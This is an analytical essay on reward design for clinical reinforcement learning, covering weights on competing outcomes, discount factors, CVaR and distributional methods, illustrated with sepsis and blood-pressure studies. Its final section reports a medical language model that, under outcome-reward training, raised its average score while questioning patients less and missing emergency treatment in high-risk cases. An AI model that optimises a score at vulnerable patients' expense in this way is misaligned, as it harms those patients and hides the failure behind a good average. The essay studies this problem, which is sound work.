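| Policy | Survive | Survive without severe disability | Score, w = 0.60 | Score, w = 0.62 | Score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 90 |
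| B | 80 | 52 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 80 |
| C | 72 | 68 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 72 |
| D | 78 | 48 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 78 |

The weight $w$ is the probability that continuity requires to exist. A patient for whom $w$ is 0.60 considers life with severe disability as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of death. Setting $w = 1$ gives the plain survival reward. Policy A is optimal under that reward, which does not account for the severe disability of 50 of the policy's 90 survivors.

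The optimal policy is C when $w = 0.60$ and A when $w = 0.62$. Per 100 patients, moving from C to A saves 18 more lives but leaves 28 fewer people free of severe disability. A team that saw only the scores might think the choice hardly mattered, because the two policies' scores differ by only about half a point in both cases. The switch occurs at $w = 28/46$, or about 0.61, and very few people could say whether their own figure was 0.60 or 0.62.

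A multi-objective method would report the *undominated* policies instead. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because more patients survive and more of the survivors are free of severe disability, so the team can discard D without deciding how to weigh survival against disability. The remaining policies, A, B and C, form the Pareto front.

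B is the kind of policy that Vamplew and colleagues had in mind. It is a compromise between A and C, but no value of $w$ gives it the highest score, so a team that tried one weight after another would never find it. This counts against fixed weights, though less than it first appears. If the hospital assigned patients at random, five-ninths to C and four-ninths to A, 80 in 100 would survive, as under B, and about 56 would be free of severe disability, compared with 52 under B. For a patient who accepts the independence axiom, this lottery is better than B. A hospital might still refuse to let chance decide which of two identical patients gets which treatment. That would be a good reason to choose B, and no weighting of the two outcomes could represent it.

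The undominated set also helps when preferences are incomplete. If a patient can say only that her $w$ is between 0.7 and 0.9, that is enough to choose A, because A has the highest score throughout that range. If her range is 0.5 to 0.7, the choice is between A and C, and the doctor can describe what life is likely to be like after each, without asking her for a more exact number.

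## The discount factor: how much later outcomes count

The discount factor determines how much the same outcome counts depending on when it happens, whereas the weight $w$ in the stroke example determined how much survival with severe disability counts compared with full recovery. Papers often give the discount factor a single line in the methods section, but its value can change which treatment is optimal.

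### Geometric discounting and the effective horizon

*Geometric* discounting uses a fixed $\gamma$ and gives a reward $k$ steps away the weight $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 95% after 5 steps, 82% after 20 and 37% after 100. Each extra step of delay reduces the weight by the same fraction, which is why the Bellman equation can use one $\gamma$ at every step.

The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Many researchers, including Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, call this sum the *effective horizon* and treat it as the number of steps a policy looks ahead. The effective horizon is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This is only a rough guide, since 37% of the total weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ lies beyond step 100. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*,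 defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps after which at most a chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the weight remains. For geometric discounting, that number is $\log \varepsilon / \log \gamma$, rounded up. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it is 299 steps. If each step lasts four hours, the effective horizon at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 17 days, and Leike's horizon is about 50 days.

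### Four reasons to discount

One reason to discount later rewards is to keep the total finite. If a process never ends, the total reward may be infinite, and two policies with infinite totals cannot be compared. A treatment that gives a patient one good day a week forever would have the same infinite total as one that gives six. With a discount, the total can never exceed the largest possible reward divided by $1-\gamma$. Leike introduces discounting to avoid this technical problem. The problem does not arise in sepsis, where every episode ends.

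Discounting also makes the calculations easier. Value iteration is guaranteed to reduce the error to 1% of its initial size within 44 passes when $\gamma = 0.9$, but the same guarantee takes 459 passes when $\gamma = 0.99$. A shorter horizon can also help learning, because estimates of distant rewards are noisy. Samiei and colleagues had a program collect 40 rewards scattered on a grid, and tried effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity. The program performed best with a horizon of about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and about 32 when they were spread out. It did worse without a discount, even though the aim was to collect as many rewards as possible.

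Sometimes $\gamma$ represents a risk that the process ends. At every step, the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$, whatever the state or treatment. It is still running after $k$ steps with probability $\gamma^k$, so the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the expected discounted sum in the same process without the risk of stopping. The value of $\gamma$ is then a factual claim that could be checked against data. This interpretation usually fits medicine poorly, because most clinical models already include death and discharge among their transitions, with probabilities that depend on the treatment. A discount meant to represent mortality would count deaths twice, the second time as if no treatment could prevent them.

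Finally, people may prefer to have a benefit sooner. In *Constructing Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Infinite-Horizon Settings*, a statistical study of treatment for chronic diseases, Ertefaie (2014) has the researcher fix $\gamma$ in advance and says that $\gamma$ "specifies our inferential goal". At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

Of these reasons, only the preference for earlier benefit is itself an ethical claim, and it needs a defence based on what patients want or what a health service owes them. The chance that the process will end matters ethically in an indirect way, because a wrong figure misstates what patients stand to gain from later treatment. Finite sums and easier calculations are good reasons for using a discount, but they cannot justify counting a later recovery for less, because they are unrelated to patients' interests.

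However, the algorithm applies the discount factor in the same way whatever the reason for choosing it, so a discount chosen for convenience can still affect patients. Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care*, used past patient records to learn when to discharge patients. Every 12 hours, their model compares the cost of more intensive care with the risk that a discharged patient will be readmitted or die within 30 days. They write that discounting "had no practical significance" in this problem, and that they used it because discounted models converge well and have many solution methods.

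In Lejarza and colleagues' model of discharge from intensive care, a discharged patient moves permanently into a "successful" or "unsuccessful" state. The model adds that state's cost, $g$, at every later step, for a discounted total of $g/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. An unsuccessful discharge therefore costs $10g$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $100g$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the model still counts each 12 hours of intensive care only once. Unless the hospital rescales $g$ to compensate, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the result of a discharge count about ten times as much against the cost of a bed. Lejarza and colleagues expect each hospital to choose its own costs, but a hospital cannot do that sensibly without knowing $\gamma$.

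### The two treatments with a discount

With a discount, the chance of staying unstable is multiplied by $\gamma$, and the values in the two-treatment example become

$$V_A = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.2\gamma}, \qquad V_C = \frac{0.25}{1 - 0.65\gamma}.$$

The two are equal when $0.4(1 - 0.65\gamma) = 0.25(1 - 0.2\gamma)$, which gives $\gamma = 5/7$, or about 0.714. (The undiscounted value of cautious care is also 5/7, by coincidence.) Below that point, aggressive care is optimal because its recoveries come sooner, even though it saves 75% of patients and cautious care saves 85.7%.

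The problem can also arise at discounts less extreme than 0.7 every four hours, because the switching point depends heavily on how the reward scores recovery and death. Terminal rewards of +1 and −1, +1 and 0, or 0 and −1 all lead to the same choice without a discount, since a higher value always means a higher chance of survival, but they can lead to different choices once a discount is applied.

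| Recovery | Death | Value of aggressive care | Value of cautious care | Aggressive care is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0.4/(1 − 0.2γ) | 0.25/(1 − 0.65γ) | below γ = 0.714 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.6/(1 − 0.2γ) | 0.3/(1 − 0.65γ) | below γ = 0.909 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.2/(1 − 0.2γ) | −0.05/(1 − 0.65γ) | never |

Discounting favours aggressive care when only recoveries are scored, because recoveries come later under cautious care. If only deaths are scored, discounting favours cautious care, under which deaths are fewer and also come later. A team that scored survival as 1 and death as 0 and chose $\gamma = 0.9$, a common value in textbook examples, would find aggressive care optimal, and about 11 more patients in every hundred would die than under cautious care.

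The example also shows that a discount can do harm only when treatments differ in how long they take. If every episode lasted exactly 18 steps and the only reward came at the end, $\gamma$ would multiply the value of every policy by the same number and not change how the policies rank.

In long-term care, a short horizon may worsen outcomes more for some patients than for others. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, modelled an app that recommends a health activity each day. A recommendation can tire the patient and make them less likely to follow later ones, while following one can tire them further or help form a habit. In simulations based on data from a trial to reduce sitting at work, choosing the best option for each day was good enough for some types of patient, but planning ahead was significantly better for others.

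### Postponing a death

Suppose that the reward for death is −100. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a death at step 5 contributes −95 to the return and a death at step 20 contributes −82. A policy that cannot save the patient can therefore gain 13 points by delaying death from step 5 to step 20, which is 60 hours if each step lasts four hours.

This incentive can outweigh a chance of rescue. Suppose survival scores +100, and the team can either try a risky operation, whose result will be known at step 5, or continue with support that will certainly fail at step 20. If the operation succeeds with probability $p$, its value is $95.1(2p - 1)$. The value of continued support is −81.8, so the operation is better only if $p$ is above 7%. Without a discount, any chance of survival would make the operation the better choice.

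Some patients would want the delay. Sixty hours may allow a daughter to arrive from abroad, and a conscious patient who is not in pain may value the time for its own sake. Others would spend those hours sedated on a ventilator, and they or their families might well refuse. The discount gives the same credit for every postponed hour, regardless of what the patient experiences. If extra time alive is part of the true objective, an intermediate reward for each day, adjusted for the patient's condition, would make that explicit and let clinicians debate the amount. A delay may also leave time for a treatment to start working, but the transition probabilities should already include that chance.

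A reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death avoids this side effect, because discounting leaves a zero unchanged. Its own side effect is that the timing of a death does not affect the score, while a slow recovery scores less than a fast one. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) uses this reward in a retrospective study of 19,287 sepsis patients.

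### Steps of one hour and steps of eight

How much a discount factor reduces the weight of a later reward depends on how long each step lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99 and four-hour steps, a reward 72 hours away is 18 steps away and keeps 83.5% of its weight. With one-hour steps, it is 72 steps away and keeps 48.5%. Keeping the same discount per hour when the step length changes from $\Delta$ to $\Delta'$ requires replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{\Delta'/\Delta}$. For example, 0.99 per four hours corresponds to 0.9975 per hour and 0.98 per eight hours.

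This matters for *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, which retrospectively compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The study was designed to change the step length and as little else as possible. All four versions used the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, 5.9% of which ended in death, and the same split into training and test patients. The study scaled the fluid dose levels to the step length. Each version learned its policy by an offline method that excludes actions the clinicians were unlikely to take.

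Testing the policies was harder, because a policy that acts every hour and one that acts every eight hours do not make comparable decisions. The study therefore tested each policy on data at all four step lengths. To test an eight-hour policy on one-hour data, the study repeated each action for eight steps. To test a one-hour policy on eight-hour data, it repeated the policy's first action across the whole eight-hour window, since the data did not record the patient's condition in between.

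Survival scored 100 and death 0, and the evaluation did not discount, so each estimated value can be read as a survival percentage. The clinicians' own figure was 94.1. These are the estimates for the more stable of the two learning methods in the study:

| Step length of the policy | 1-hour data | 2-hour data | 4-hour data | 8-hour data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
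| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6* | 91.4* | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

The asterisks mark estimates that depend on fewer patients than the study's minimum. The study concludes that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall, and questions the field's usual four-hour steps.

The differences are small for such a conclusion. Only one of the sixteen 95% confidence intervals, for the two-hour policy on one-hour data (94.12 to 97.98), lies entirely above the clinicians' figure. After patients are weighted by how well their recorded treatments matched the policy, that estimate rests on the equivalent of about 47 patients, from a test set of some 2,750. The other learning method gave less stable results, and more of them fell below the clinicians' figure. The study also lists its weaknesses, including minimum sample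 sizes chosen by hand and the exclusion of stays shorter than eight hours.

All four versions were trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, so the comparison changed both the length of the step and the preference for early recovery. The effective horizon was 100 hours for the one-hour policy and 800 hours for the eight-hour policy. At the end of an 80-hour history, the longest recorded, survival counted for 45 points in the one-hour version and 90 in the eight-hour version. This difference may have had little effect, because discounting matters only to the extent that treatment changes when patients recover. Repeating the training with the same discount per hour would show how much it mattered.

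### Training with 0.99 and evaluating with 1

Tang and colleagues also trained their policies with $\gamma = 0.99$ and evaluated them with $\gamma = 1$. There is a good case for this difference, because the undiscounted value is the one clinicians can interpret, as the percentage of patients who survive. The discount in training is then only a tool for learning, and the grid experiments of Samiei and colleagues show that discounting during training can help even when the final score is undiscounted.

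The drawback is that a policy that is optimal at a discount factor of 0.99 may not be optimal when evaluated at 1, and the evaluation does not show whether a better policy exists. In the two-treatment example, with survival scored as 1 and death as 0, training at $\gamma = 0.9$ selects aggressive care. Evaluating that policy at $\gamma = 1$ correctly gives 75% survival, but does not show that cautious care would give 85.7%. Training at $\gamma = 0.99$ selects cautious care, so the mismatch does no harm in that case. A research team can check for this problem by retraining with several discount factors and seeing whether the recommended treatments change.

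### Discounting over years

For decades, health economists have discounted future health to compare treatments whose costs and benefits fall in different years. They usually measure health in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY.

Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use this practice in reinforcement learning. They simulated treatment for high blood pressure in American adults aged 50 to 54, choosing each year among 21 combinations of drug doses. The reward for each year is the patient's quality of life minus a small deduction for the burden of taking the drugs, and $\gamma$ is 0.97 per year. They justify the discount as a preference for immediate over delayed health benefits. Their model includes death as a separate state, so the discount does not represent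 the risk of dying.

At this rate, a healthy year counts for 74% of its full weight if it is ten years away and 40% if it is thirty years away. This especially affects preventive treatment, because a patient bears the burden of the drugs from the first year, while the stroke they prevent might have happened decades later.

Some of the reported results are hard to reconcile with the discount. Chen and Marrero report 32.35 discounted QALYs for the healthiest patients in the low-risk group. With a discount factor of 0.97 per year, a patient would have to live about 116 years in full health to reach that total. For people in their early fifties, 32 is a plausible number of undiscounted years, so the figures were probably not discounted in the way the paper describes.

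The rate of 3% a year is a convention. An American expert panel on cost-effectiveness recommended it in 2016 for both costs and health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, set 3.5% for both in its 2022 manual but allowed 1.5% for some treatments with very long-lasting benefits. Dutch guidelines from 2016 used 4% for costs and 1.5% for health.

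Economists disagree about whether to discount health. Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that it is indefensible to count someone's enjoyment for less merely because it comes later. The objection is strongest when the later benefit goes to somebody else, as with a vaccination programme that protects people who are now children. If a patient would rather have good years now than in old age, a doctor has some reason to respect that choice because it concerns her own life. But a national discount rate of 3% is not evidence that any particular patient has this preference.

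In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin published the best-known argument for discounting health at the same rate as money. Suppose that a programme costs £1 million and produces 100 QALYs, or £10,000 per QALY. If costs are discounted at 4% and health at 1.5%, postponing the whole programme by a year reduces the cost per QALY to about £9,760. Each further year's delay reduces it again, so waiting always looks better and the programme never starts. This is a serious problem for someone choosing when to start a programme, but less so for a health service that has to decide now whether to pay for a particular drug. The argument doesn't show that 3% is the right rate, since equal rates of zero would also avoid the paradox.

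Whatever the right annual rate is, the discount used in sepsis research is too steep to be based on it. A reward 72 hours away keeps 99.97% of its weight at a rate of 3% a year. A discount of 0.99 per four-hour step leaves a reward a year away with less than a billionth of its weight, which doesn't match any patient's preferences. In intensive care, a discount of 0.99 only makes sense as a tool for learning, and a team that wanted to follow health economists would in practice set $\gamma$ to 1.

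### Alternatives to a fixed discount

The simplest alternative is a *finite horizon*, which gives equal weight to every reward up to a deadline and none to anything after it. For example, a study might count survival to 90 days. A finite horizon is easy to explain to clinicians, and the sum of rewards is always finite, but a death on day 91 counts as a success. The best policy can also depend on the time left, as in the two-treatment example with a deadline. Lejarza and colleagues describe an earlier finite-horizon model of patients with pneumonia-related sepsis, in which the level of illness at which it was best to discharge a patient changed over the course of the stay. Ertefaie points out that the standard finite-horizon methods work backwards from the last decision, and treatment for diabetes has no last decision that a researcher could fix in advance.

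For processes that continue indefinitely, one can maximise the *average reward* per step:

$$\rho^{\pi} = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_N\big].$$

The long-run average reward counts all times equally, which suits a condition that needs the same daily decision for decades. But anything that lasts only a limited time, including a bad first year, has no effect on the average. For a single patient in the two-treatment example, the average is zero under every policy, because the rewards stop when the patient recovers or dies.

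The average becomes informative if a new patient takes the bed as soon as it is free, but it then measures results per review of the bed, not per patient. Aggressive care averages 0.4 per review and cautious care 0.25, so aggressive care is optimal by this standard. Over 100 reviews, a bed with aggressive care produces 60 recoveries and 20 deaths, compared with 30 recoveries and 5 deaths under cautious care. This might be the right standard for a field hospital with a long queue of dying patients. A doctor who owes the patient in the bed the best chance of survival would reject it, because a larger share of patients recover under cautious care.

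*Blackwell optimality* keeps the discount factor but removes the need to choose its value. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some number below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every $\gamma$ between that number and 1. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever the states and actions are finite. Cautious care is Blackwell optimal under all three ways of scoring recovery and death. A Blackwell optimal policy uses the treatment that saves more patients, even if it works more slowly. If two treatments save equally many patients, it uses the faster one, as long as recovery earns a positive reward.

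Its practical weakness is that nobody knows in advance how close to 1 the discount has to be, and convergence slows as $\gamma$ rises. Raising $\gamma$ until the answer stops changing is not a reliable solution. Samiei and colleagues compare an option that gives a reward of 10 at once with one that gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50. The immediate 10 is optimal when $\gamma$ is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72, and the other option is optimal in between. Someone who tried only 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would get the same answer each time and wrongly conclude that it was also optimal in the long run. A drug with a large benefit in the second month and an equally large harm in the third would produce the same pattern.

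People's choices often fit *hyperbolic discounting* better than geometric discounting. A common form gives a reward $d$ days away the weight $1/(1 + kd)$, which falls quickly at first and slowly later, and this leads to reversals of preference. Suppose $k = 1$, skipping a painful physiotherapy session brings relief worth 10 that day, and attending brings a benefit worth 15 the next day. Ten days before the session, the relief is worth $10/11 = 0.91$ and the benefit $15/12 = 1.25$, so the patient plans to attend. On the day itself, the relief is worth 10 and the benefit 7.5, so she stays at home. Geometric discounting cannot produce this reversal, because the comparison is always between 10 and $15\gamma$, however far away the session is.

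These reversals break temporal γ-indifference, the condition on time in the theorem about rewards. They also break the Bellman equation, which assumes that tomorrow's decisions will follow today's plan. They arise partly from the shape of the curve and partly because the patient measures the delay afresh from each new day. Leike explains that a discount is consistent over time if each date keeps the same weight whenever the decision maker considers it. Hyperbolic discounting may therefore help to predict whether she will attend, but it is a poor guide to which treatment would serve her best, unless she endorses the change of mind on reflection.

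It is also possible to use several horizons at once. Hyperbolic weights can themselves be written as a mixture of geometric ones,

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd} = \int_0^1 \gamma^{kd}\, d\gamma,$$

so a program can learn separate values for many discount factors and then combine them. Samiei and colleagues go further and let the program learn how much weight to give each horizon in each state. They tested this on three grid tasks in succession, each worth about 40 points, and the program earned between 36 and 40 points in every run. But in the last task, about half of the ten runs gave most of the weight to discount factors that had performed poorly on their own. The program also needs a standard by which to adjust the weights, and here that standard was the undiscounted return. A hospital that used this method would still have to decide how much later outcomes should count.

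## Expectation, rare harms and hard limits

The last part of the criterion is the expectation, which replaces all the returns that a policy might produce with their average.

In an invented example, policy A always gives a return of 80. Policy B gives 90 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, where −100 stands for a grave injury caused by the treatment. The mean return under B is $0.95 \times 90 - 0.05 \times 100 = 80.5$, so B is optimal. If a hospital treats 100 patients under B instead of A, about 95 gain 10 points each and about five lose 180 each. The gains total 950 and the losses 900, and only the difference of 50 affects the comparison.

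*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. At 5%, it is 80 for policy A and −100 for policy B. A formula that also works when the cut-off falls in the middle of a group of equal returns is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\nu}\Big\{\nu - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu - G)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(\nu - G)^+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold $\nu$, or zero if it does not. For policy B, a threshold of 90 gives a shortfall of 190 in 5% of cases, so the result is $90 - 190 = -100$.

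| Share of worst cases averaged | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | −100 |
| 10% | 80 | −5 |
| 50% | 80 | 71 |
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | 80 | 80.5 |

Policy B comes out ahead only when the average covers more than the worst 95% of cases.

Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prefers CVaR to two older measures, mean minus variance and value at risk. Subtracting the variance from the mean can penalise high returns. If one treatment always gives 0 and a second gives 0 or 10 with equal chance, the second is never worse, but its mean of 5 minus its variance of 25 is −20, while the first scores 0. *Value at risk* is a single quantile of the returns, so it doesn't measure how bad the returns below that quantile are. At the 10% level it is 90 for policy B, and it would still be 90 if the injury scored −10,000.

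In much sepsis research, none of these measures would usefully change how policies are ranked. If the only reward is +1 for survival or −1 for death, without a discount, the chance of survival determines the whole distribution of returns, so the expected return preserves all the information in it. CVaR at 5% would lose information, since it is −1 for every policy under which at least 5% of patients die and so can't distinguish a 6% death rate from a 30% one. Risk measures become useful when the return can take three or more values, for example when it also includes disability or injuries from treatment.

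### Risk aversion inside the utility

A defender of maximising expected reward can reply that the numbers already include aversion to risk. If 80, 90 and −100 are utilities under the expected-utility axioms, they represent which gambles the patient would accept. On this scale, she would accept up to about a 5.3% chance of the injury (10/190) to move from 80 to 90. Policy B carries a 5% chance, so she should choose it. If that appals her, −100 was the wrong number for the injury. At −110 she would be indifferent between the policies, and at anything lower she would choose A.

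This reply is correct for utilities, but researchers rarely obtain their rewards by asking people about gambles. The return is usually a total of something, such as days without symptoms or points on an organ-failure score, and a patient may reasonably be risk-averse in those units. Expected-utility theory handles this by applying a curved function $u$ to the whole return and maximising $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$. With a suitable curve, one loss of 180 points outweighs 18 gains of 10 points each.

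CVaR has no such backing, because it conflicts with the independence axiom. Suppose that 10% of patients suffer a catastrophe with a return of −200, whichever policy the hospital uses. The worst 5% of cases then have a return of −200 under both policies, so CVaR at 5% no longer favours A, even though the choice matters just as much to the other 90% of patients. A hospital might still want to know the average result in its worst cases, but it would be odd to choose treatments by that figure alone.

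### Why the state must carry the past

Curving the utility creates a problem for the Bellman equation, which relies on the return being a sum. Suppose the return is a patient's number of good days and her utility is its square root. One treatment gives her 36 more good days for certain, and another gives 100 or none with equal chance. If she has had no good days so far, the certain treatment is better, with a utility of 6 against an average of 5. If she has already had 96, the gamble is better, with an average utility of 11.9 against 11.5. The best treatment differs even though her present condition and her prospects are the same in both cases.

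No reward for each separate step can reproduce this, because $\sqrt{G_1 + G_2}$ is not a function of the first part plus a function of the second. The state has to include what the patient has accumulated so far. (Exponential utility is an exception when there is no discount. Since $e^{-k(G_1+G_2)} = e^{-kG_1}e^{-kG_2}$, the past multiplies the score of every option by the same factor and cannot change their order.)

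The same repair works for CVaR. Once the threshold $\nu$ is fixed, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall below it, which is an expected-utility problem with a kinked utility. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes the method that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott proposed in 2011. They add a number $z$ to the state and update it after every step:

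$$z' = \frac{z + r(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

If $z$ starts at $-\nu$, it tracks how far the patient is above or below the threshold. Dividing by $\gamma$ rescales the running total to match the discount weights that apply from the next step. A second search finds the best threshold. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), later work extended the idea to general utility functions and a wider family of risk measures.

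The extra number, like the running total of fluid, multiplies the states that hospital records have to cover. The learning signal is also sparse, because a shortfall counts only at the end of the episode and only in cases that fall below the threshold.

Some problems do not need the extra number. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves this for decisions about when to stop, where the reward depends only on the time and the state at the moment of stopping. No reward accumulates before then, so there is none to record. Deciding when to take a patient off a ventilator could have this form if only the patient's condition that day and the length of the wait mattered.

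### Plans that are later rejected

Suppose a team uses CVaR at 10%, and 90% of patients recover smoothly with a return of 100. The other 10% deteriorate. For them, the team can choose standard rescue treatment, with a guaranteed return of 20, or an operation that gives 60 or 0 with equal chance.

On admission, the worst 10% of cases are exactly the patients who will deteriorate. Their average return is 20 with standard treatment and 30 with the operation, so the best plan is to operate if a patient deteriorates. But suppose the team applies the same measure again once a patient has deteriorated, this time to the outcomes still possible. The worst 10% of operations give 0 and standard treatment gives 20, so the team switches to standard treatment, even though its original plan already accounted for the deterioration.

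*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes this as a general weakness of *static* risk measures, which apply to the total return as seen from the start. A policy that is optimal at one stage can stop being optimal at the next simply because new information has arrived. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) calls a family of problems consistent over time if the strategy that was optimal at the start remains optimal for every later problem, and shows that this depends on what the state includes. In the example, a team that carried the admission threshold forward would operate, as planned. Whether it should is an ethical question, because operating improves the average result of the hospital's worst cases, but the patient experiences only their own result.

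A *dynamic* risk measure avoids the reversal by applying CVaR again at every step, working backwards from the end. The deteriorated patient gets standard treatment, as already specified in the plan made on admission. The drawback is that the measure becomes more pessimistic with each random step. Rigter gives an example with two steps, each with two equally likely results, so there are four equally likely final costs. The two highest are 2 and 4, so the static CVaR at 50% is their average, 3. The dynamic CVaR is 4, because it is calculated from the worse result at both steps. With 18 reviews and an even chance of a bad result at each, the same method would base the plan on 18 bad results in a row, which has a probability of one in 262,144.

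### Learning the whole distribution

Ordinary Q-learning stores only the mean return for each state and action, so nobody can recover the worst 5% from it afterwards. *Distributional reinforcement learning* stores an estimate of the full distribution. The return becomes a random variable $Z$, which satisfies

$$Z^{\pi}(s,a) \stackrel{D}{=} r(s,a) + \gamma Z^{\pi}(s',a'),$$

where the symbol in the middle means that the two sides have the same distribution. In practice, a program might divide the possible returns into bins and learn a probability for each. After observing a reward and a next state, it takes the distribution for that next state, shrinks it by $\gamma$, shifts it by the reward, and moves its estimate for the earlier state towards the result. A team can then compute CVaR, or any other measure, for each treatment.

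Chen and Marrero, whose simulated blood-pressure study supplied the example of yearly discounting, instead used this method to try to give patients with similar risk factors similar prospects. They used survey data to give each simulated patient individual transition probabilities and rewards, and sorted the patients into three groups by cardiovascular risk. The patient with the highest expected return in each group served as the reference. Their "boosted" algorithm penalises differences between the return distributions of patients in the same group. When a patient's estimate is too far from the reference, the algorithm replaces it with a mixture that can include the reference patient's distribution.

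The comparison was with ordinary distributional learning, Q-learning and a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. These are the gaps, in quality-adjusted life years, between the best-off and worst-off patient of each group:

| Risk group | Boosted | Distributional | Deep Q-network | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.53 | 2.60 | 2.97 | 3.14 |
| Intermediate | 0.37 | 2.17 | 2.64 | 3.14 |
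| High | 0.41 | 2.72 | 2.90 | 3.56 |

Compared with ordinary distributional learning, the worst-off patients gained about two years each, and the best-off patients lost nothing. (The totals are hard to reconcile with the study's discount, so the gaps are more informative as comparisons than as numbers of years.)

This result calls for caution because the algorithm acts on learned estimates of the return. Mixing one patient's estimate with another's brings the estimates closer whether or not the patients' health outcomes would also become closer. A patient with a higher underlying risk of stroke, for example, may do worse under all 21 treatments. Chen and Marrero acknowledge that errors in the estimates remain a practical difficulty and that any fault in their simulator carries over into the policies.

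Their results also show that aiming for a smaller gap can leave every patient worse off. With a different penalty at a high weight, the gap in the high-risk group fell to 0.25, smaller than in the main result, but even the best-off patient had only 13.62 quality-adjusted life years instead of 19.78.

The algorithm also does not avoid risk in the sense of the earlier examples. It still selects the treatment with the highest expected return, so it would choose policy B over policy A. Reducing the spread caused by chance in one patient's treatment need not reduce the spread between patients, or vice versa.

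### A better average and worse emergencies

Averaging over patients can also hide a decline in a small group. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical language model on simulated cases in which it asks for findings one at a time and then commits to an action. In the diagnostic task, each patient has chest or abdominal symptoms and a hidden severity. The model can ask about 18 findings, at a cost of 0.03 each, before choosing one of five actions. The reward is

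$$R = U(\text{severity}, \text{action}) - 0.03 \times \text{number of questions},$$

where $U$ is a table of scores that the researchers wrote by hand. Because they built the simulator, they could also calculate the best possible policy exactly. It asks 3.9 questions on average.

The model was trained in two main ways. With the *outcome reward*, it received only $R$, at the end. With the *dense reward*, it also received credit during training for each answer that reduced uncertainty about the hidden severity. Under both rewards, the model made eight attempts at each case, and training reinforced those that scored higher than the others. All the test scores use $R$ alone, so the extra credit could not inflate them.

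A separate task involved repeat prescriptions, where the model had first learned from examples of careful questioning.

| Task and training | Mean reward, all cases | Mean reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before training | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, outcome reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Diagnosis, dense reward | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Prescriptions, after learning from examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
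| Prescriptions, outcome reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Prescriptions, dense reward | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Training on the outcome reward raised the average score in both tasks but lowered the score in high-risk cases. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the best policy collects four findings and then starts emergency treatment. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient without starting emergency treatment. Such failures barely affect the average because only two of the 60 diagnosis test cases were high-risk. The 0.062 drop in their score lowered the overall average by about 0.002, while shorter questioning and better choices elsewhere raised it by 0.036.

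Two cases are far too few to measure the decline, and Murphy and Saenz call it an illustration. The evidence that the dense reward helps is somewhat stronger for the 35 moderate cases. Averaged over three training runs, the share of these cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the best possible score rose from 38% to 67%. The dense reward hardly helped in the prescription task, which had seven high-risk cases and a single run. Its weight also needs tuning. In a third task, on doses of blood thinners, the model asked too few questions at a weight of 0.03, and at 0.2 it asked 4.1 where the best policy needs about 2.8. The high-risk decline did not recur in this task. The outcome reward raised the score for patients at high risk of clots, apparently because the model had learned to treat aggressively on little information.

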